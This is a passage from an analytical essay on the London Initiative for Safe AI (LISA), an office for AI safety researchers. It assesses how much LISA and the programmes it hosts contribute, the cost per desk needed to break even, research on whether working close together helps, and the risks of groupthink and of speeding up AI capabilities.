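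Ryan Kidd of MATS has argued that their alternatives were worse than this suggests. He said many of the applicants MATS rejected were very capable, some with AI safety research experience, and could not find better options. He thought the right comparison was with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there. That comparison is fair for MATS, but it makes LISA's effect harder to isolate, because the alternative to MATS also includes a hub like LISA. MATS or ARENA could get better evidence by following the people who narrowly missed a place and seeing how many entered the field anyway.

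Graduates' job placements are also hard to interpret. In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their skills and 30 with strengthening their CVs. Better skills add to what the field can do, but few posts are open to juniors, so a stronger CV may only help a graduate get a post that another good candidate would have filled.

Many people attend more than one programme. Of 647 current and former fellows of nine fellowships, including MATS and Pivotal, 21.5% had done at least one other. Seven people had gone directly between MATS and ARENA.

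Suppose Ruth took ARENA, then joined MATS, then spent a year at a LISA desk, and now works at the AI Security Institute. ARENA, MATS and LISA can each truthfully report one person who went on to work in AI safety. Adding up their reports would count Ruth three times, although each organisation's percentage would still be correct.

Even if Ruth is counted only once, it is still unclear how much each organisation helped her. To use invented numbers, if she had a 50% chance of an AI safety career before ARENA, and ARENA raised it to 60%, MATS to 85% and the desk at LISA to 90%, then the three organisations together added 0.4 of a career. LISA added 0.05 of that, yet the three organisations' reports would add up to three careers. If Ruth had gone to LISA without the training or a reference from MATS, the desk might have made a bigger difference, or LISA might not have admitted her.

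Some organisations are also counted more than once. MATS lists Apollo Research and Leap Labs among the organisations its alumni co-founded, and both were among LISA's first tenants. Pivotal lists Catalyze Impact as a product of its fellowship, and Catalyze Impact lists eleven organisations of its own.

### What hosting can add

A programme that lasts a few weeks has little reason to rent and equip its own office. It can use LISA's for as long as the cohort needs it, and its staff can spend their time on teaching. ARENA 8.0's participants rated the value of being at LISA 9.4 out of 10 on average, and many said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner.

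ARENA can find visiting speakers more easily because some of them work in LISA's building. ARENA 8.0 had at least two speakers a week, including researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI Security Institute. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research spoke twice and gave careers advice, which let participants question a possible employer and Apollo meet potential applicants.

How much the cohorts meet depends on their programmes' dates. ARENA 8.0 ended on Friday 26 June 2026 and Pivotal's fellows started the following Monday, so the two groups did not overlap. LASR Labs began on 20 July and overlapped with Pivotal for almost six weeks. ARENA's participants met people from other fellowships, and several valued this highly. LISA could probably arrange more such meetings by coordinating the programmes' dates.

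It would then have to fit more people into the office at once. Four of ARENA's 26 participants already found the workspace so crowded that it affected their concentration, and some complained about talks held next to the desks.

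## Whether a shared office speeds up research

Crowded desks suggest at least that people want to use LISA's office. It is harder to tell whether they do better research there, because LISA has published only a short record of its members' work, nearly all of it from the first few months.

### LISA's early record

In its funding application, LISA named five papers with authors who worked mainly from its offices. One describes a lie detector that asks an AI model unrelated questions. Another reports the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on the statement "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. A third uses sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

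LISA can take little credit for these well-known papers. All five appeared online in September or early October 2023, and the office only opened in September, so most of the research must predate it. Some of the work may have taken place in the London office that MATS used before LISA existed, which would support the case for shared offices but not for LISA's own contribution. Anthropic also published results very similar to those of the sparse autoencoder paper in October 2023, so the field would have had the technique within weeks anyway.

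LISA also credited its residents with helping to develop six research agendas during the MATS extension, including sparse autoencoders, developmental interpretability (studying how a model's abilities form during training) and definitions of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). At least one of the six, conditioning predictive models, was older than the office, as other researchers had published a long paper on it in February 2023. LISA reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the government's AI Safety Institute and several universities had hired its residents. It did not say how many were hired or how long they had spent at LISA.

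The testimonials are more useful because they describe how the office helped. LISA published five from organisations, and they include several specific events:

- Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs met her first full-time research employee, an ARENA graduate, in the office.
- One participant in the MATS extension took a job at a LISA member organisation, and several others began projects with LISA members they had not worked with closely before.
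- BlueDot Impact found extra facilitators at the last minute for workshops with the British government.
- Marius Hobbhahn reported that Apollo Research had started several research collaborations through LISA, and that its staff saved time because LISA organised food and equipment.

A job offer or a new collaboration is better evidence than general praise. But members of LISA's advisory board wrote four of the five testimonials, and the fifth came from BlueDot Impact, whose co-founder Jamie Bernardi was the board's remaining member. The board members knew the office well, but according to Fox and colleagues, they had all contributed significantly to founding LISA and had helped write its launch announcement.

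ARENA's testimonial is mostly about an earlier office. In it, Callum McDougall praised running ARENA's second bootcamp beside MATS participants, but he was still looking forward to holding the third at LISA. Henry Sleight makes the boldest claim, that this round of the MATS extension "would not have been possible without LISA". LISA may well have saved MATS a lot of trouble, but it grew out of MATS's London operation. Without it, MATS would more likely have rented an office itself than cancelled the extension.

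### What became of the plans

LISA has delivered the parts of its plan that mainly need a building. It has hosted a series of training programmes, and its events draw sizeable audiences. More than 120 people signed up for Will MacAskill's talk, according to LISA's public calendar. Sixty-one people attended *Dine & Align*, a dinner to which LISA invited 30 fellows from two Cambridge programmes.

There is much less evidence that LISA offered the services it planned beyond an office. At launch, the founders described fiscal sponsorship as "upcoming", but LISA did not mention it when it advertised for a chief executive in early 2025. The planned research fellowships probably never began. LISA's Charity Commission entry lists providing buildings, services and advice, and sponsoring or undertaking research, but not making grants to individuals, which is a separate category on the register.

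The founders also promised to evaluate residents' impact routinely, to make sure that LISA was still the best place to support their work. LISA does not appear to have published any such evaluation or any later impact report. The 2025 advertisement listed "impact analyses" among the new chief executive's duties. LISA may have reviewed its residents privately, and its funders may have seen the results. English charities have to describe their achievements in an annual report, so LISA will eventually have to publish something. As of May 2026, the Commission's entry listed no accounts.

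Even a simple review would help. LISA could ask everyone who left in a given year which collaborations and jobs began in the office, then ask the other people involved whether they agreed. It could also track what happened to applicants it turned away only because it had no free desk.

### How large the benefit would have to be

The budgets in LISA's funding application help to estimate how much good the office needs to do to justify its cost. The basic budget of $1.22 million comes to about $10,000 a year for each of 120 places, and the "core" budget of $2.28 million, which includes subsidised desks, comes to $19,000. The second figure is likely to be closer to the full cost of a place, because the basic budget probably relied on members to pay more of the rent.

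As an illustration, suppose that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, which is what LISA expected to spend on each research fellow, and that their work is worth exactly that much. A $19,000 place then pays for itself if it makes the researcher 19% more productive. That is nearly a full extra day's work every week. The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Net cost per researcher | Gain needed to break even |
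|---|---|---|
| Basic budget, all 120 places full | $10,200 | 10% |
| Core budget, all 120 places full | $19,000 | 19% |
| Core budget, all places full, and each researcher would otherwise need a $6,000 desk elsewhere | $13,000 | 13% |
| Core budget, only 80 places full | $28,500 | 29% |

The $6,000 desk and the 80 filled places are invented figures, but both matter in practice. Having Apollo Research at LISA adds little cost, because it would have to rent an office elsewhere if it left, but Ruth, the MATS graduate who works from her flat, would otherwise pay nothing for a desk. Some places may go unused, as 17% of one MATS extension group in London hardly came to the office at all. The 19% also depends on the value of the work, and falls to 9.5% if a researcher's work is worth $200,000 a year.

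A 19% gain for 120 people is equivalent to about 23 extra full-time researchers, and LISA could achieve some of this by helping a few people a great deal. If the office helps someone find a co-founder, or keeps a good researcher from giving up, that person may account for more of the benefit than a dozen residents who work slightly faster. An average from a survey of residents could easily miss this.

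### What studies of proximity have found

People who choose to work near one another often already have something in common, which could itself explain why they collaborate. The best studies therefore use cases where someone else decided who sat where.

Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied one of the largest technology co-working hubs in the United States. Its managers filled empty offices from a waiting list, so the 251 start-ups had little choice of neighbours. The researchers tracked the software each start-up used to build its website and recorded when it adopted something another start-up on its floor already used. Start-ups within 20 metres of each other were 2.5 percentage points more likely to copy at least one technology. Beyond 20 metres, they influenced each other no more than start-ups on different floors did.

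Kitchens and other common areas extended the distance over which start-ups copied each other's technology. *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that start-ups 21 to 30 metres apart were over four percentage points more likely to copy a technology if they shared a common area. Start-ups at that distance without one showed no increase.

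Socialising also mattered. The hub held a weekly lunch for about 250 people, and close neighbours were more likely to go to the same lunches. Start-ups learned most from neighbours who differed from them in market, technology and the gender of their teams, provided they socialised. Start-ups with a moderate mix of neighbours were also more likely to raise money, but only if they went to the lunches. This last result is weaker evidence because start-ups chose whether to go, and sociable founders may be better at raising money anyway.

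The study supports LISA's practice of serving lunch and dinner to everyone. It doesn't show that joining a hub is better than working elsewhere, because every start-up in the sample was already inside one. Choosing website software is also much simpler than choosing a research question. The results apply most directly to LISA's next office, which will have six floors to the hub's five and somewhat less space than its 100,000 square feet. If the distances between tenants are similar, only about one pair in twenty will be both on the same floor and within 20 metres. Unless LISA plans its seating and kitchens carefully, most tenants will therefore gain little from sharing the office.

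Academic laboratories also provide evidence. During asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris, laboratories had to move in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little say in where they went. Catalini (2018, *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*) found that two laboratories became 3.5 times as likely to collaborate once they were neighbours. The effect came mostly from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. Laboratories that later moved apart collaborated about as often as they had when they were neighbours.

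The quality of joint work became more variable. Neighbouring laboratories were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter, but they also took on more weak projects, probably because trying one took so little effort. Both effects reversed after laboratories separated.

This is good evidence for LISA's claim that proximity helps people find collaborators, because the subjects were scientists who had little say in where they moved. It applies best to newcomers, since established researchers in a field as small as AI safety often already know one another from conferences and online forums. Even a 3.5-fold increase leaves the probability of collaboration small, because most pairs of laboratories on a large campus never work together.

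If proximity mainly helps people meet, they may not need to share an office for long. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, concludes that proximity is very important for starting a working relationship but much less so once it exists. Catalini cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which scientists from one university who shared a room for 90 minutes were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. On this evidence, LISA's events and short visits may do more good per pound than its long-term desks, since it could run many 90-minute sessions for the cost of one desk. However, Catalini found that pairs that moved apart produced fewer highly cited papers, even though they went on working together.

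The largest study, *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022), is the least relevant to a London office. It analysed 20 million papers and 4 million patents, and counted a paper as disruptive if later work tended to cite it without citing its predecessors. Among teams based in a single city, 28% of papers were disruptive, compared with 22% for teams spread over more than 600 kilometres. Much of this gap came from other differences between the teams, and it shrank to 20.4% against 19.5% after the researchers accounted for field, period, team size, the individual authors and other factors. Remote teams' papers were less disruptive but received more citations on average.

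Lin and colleagues' findings on junior researchers matter more for LISA. They used authors' statements about who did what in nearly 90,000 papers, and found that the same scientist helped to conceive the research in 63% of cases when working with people in the same city and 51% when working remotely. In teams from one city, a little-cited author was about as likely to develop the idea with a famous colleague as with an equal. In remote teams, the chance fell from 33% with an equal to 23% in the most unequal pairs. Remote juniors more often ran experiments that someone else had designed. If distance is part of the cause, working remotely is a serious disadvantage for people who need to learn to choose good research questions.

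But "onsite" in this study means in the same city. Ruth and a mentor in London would count as an onsite team even if she always worked from her flat, while she and a MATS mentor in Berkeley would count as a remote team even if she came to LISA every day. The study therefore doesn't show whether Ruth should take a desk in Shoreditch. It does support having more senior researchers in London, which LISA can encourage but not guarantee.

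All three studies are about collaboration, influence or citations. None measured how much working in a specialist office increases a researcher's output, so they can't show whether LISA reaches 19% or any other break-even figure. They also predate AI systems that can do much of a junior researcher's coding. LISA's founders promised neighbours who could help set up a machine-learning package, which is probably less valuable now, but Ruth would still benefit from a neighbour who can tell her that her question isn't worth asking.

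### What funders and other hubs have learned

Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to LISA in March 2025, when it had more than a year of results to consider. In a brief public explanation, it wrote that LISA reduces risks from AI by "supporting and empowering the London AI safety community" and providing infrastructure for other projects. It gave no estimate of how much more LISA's residents achieve. Open Philanthropy was probably satisfied with its previous grant, since it renewed its funding, and it may have seen private evidence. It may also have judged that a community as large as London's needs an office whether or not anyone can measure the effect.

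Unlike LISA, GovAI set up an office for its own researchers and fellows before offering space to others, having moved its main office from Oxford to King's Cross in April 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It spent about a fifth of its $11.9 million budget that year, or roughly $2.4 million, on premises and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out the new office. That was slightly more than LISA's core budget for 120 places, while GovAI ended the year with 40 full-time staff and also hosted fellows. LISA's early estimates therefore look modest for the field.

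GovAI has not published how many people used its co-working space or what they gained from it. It presumably thought the experiment worthwhile, since it intends to keep running the office as a hub for visitors and guests. GovAI needs an office for its own work anyway, so an extra visitor costs it little. LISA has no research staff of its own, so the case for paying its rent depends much more on the benefits to its members.

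The most discouraging example is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and closed its shared offices in Berkeley in March 2023, six months before LISA opened. Its leaders had come to doubt that expanding the community around the offices was good for the world, partly because some of that community's work seemed to speed up AI development. They were more concerned about this than about how well people worked in the offices, and the same concern applies to LISA.

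### Groupthink, insularity and faster AI

Sharing an office can also make people think alike. In Paris, Catalini found that neighbouring laboratories grew more similar in the topics they studied and the literature they cited, while those that moved apart diverged. That threatens LISA's plan to support many independent agendas. If residents gradually adopt their neighbours' assumptions, their agendas will be more likely to fail together, even if there are still many of them.

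Fox and colleagues anticipated groupthink. They promised to look for humility and curiosity in applicants and to keep reviewing which areas of research had the most impact. Seeking humble people is sensible, but it is hard to see how an admissions committee would test for humility, and the reviews could worsen groupthink if everyone then moved towards the same areas. Admitting people who disagree is a better safeguard. The American co-working study suggests that this would also help residents learn, since start-ups gained most from neighbours unlike themselves. But dissimilar start-ups were less likely to go to lunch together, so LISA would have to make some effort to bring different residents together.

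LISA reserves its office for AI safety professionals, which also keeps out people who might question the field's basic assumptions, such as machine-learning researchers who think the risks are exaggerated. LISA has some protection against becoming insular. A British civil servant worked regularly from the office in its early months, the PIBBSS Fellowship brought in people from other disciplines, and Tarbell's journalists have since arrived. But most of these people had already decided AI safety was worth their time. LISA could invite informed critics to its lunchtime talks at almost no cost, without giving them access to sensitive research.

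The hardest objection to answer is that LISA could help advance AI capabilities. In their announcement, the founders listed three main risks: that residents would underperform, that LISA would fail to attract good researchers, and that other institutions would make it redundant. They did not discuss the possibility that good researchers at LISA would make AI more powerful. The omission is surprising so soon after Lightcone's decision, especially because LISA co-founder Christian Smith had worked in operations at Lightcone.

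LISA could contribute to AI capabilities in two ways. Its residents may publish methods that companies use to build stronger models, and they may take jobs at those companies and later move from safety work to other projects. LISA counts jobs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind as successes, and it has no control over what people do after they leave LISA.

One reasonable reply is that LISA selects people for their commitment to its mission, and many of its residents work on subjects such as deception and evaluation, which help others to notice dangerous behaviour. Another is that the leading companies have thousands of staff and AI systems that already do much of their research, so an office for a few hundred people is unlikely to change their speed very much. But if LISA's residents are too few to affect how fast companies make AI more powerful, LISA has to explain why they are numerous enough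 to make it safer. The best answer is that far more people already work on capabilities than on safety, so an extra safety researcher makes more difference. That is true only of researchers whose work mainly helps safety, and LISA's admissions committee would have to be able to recognise them.
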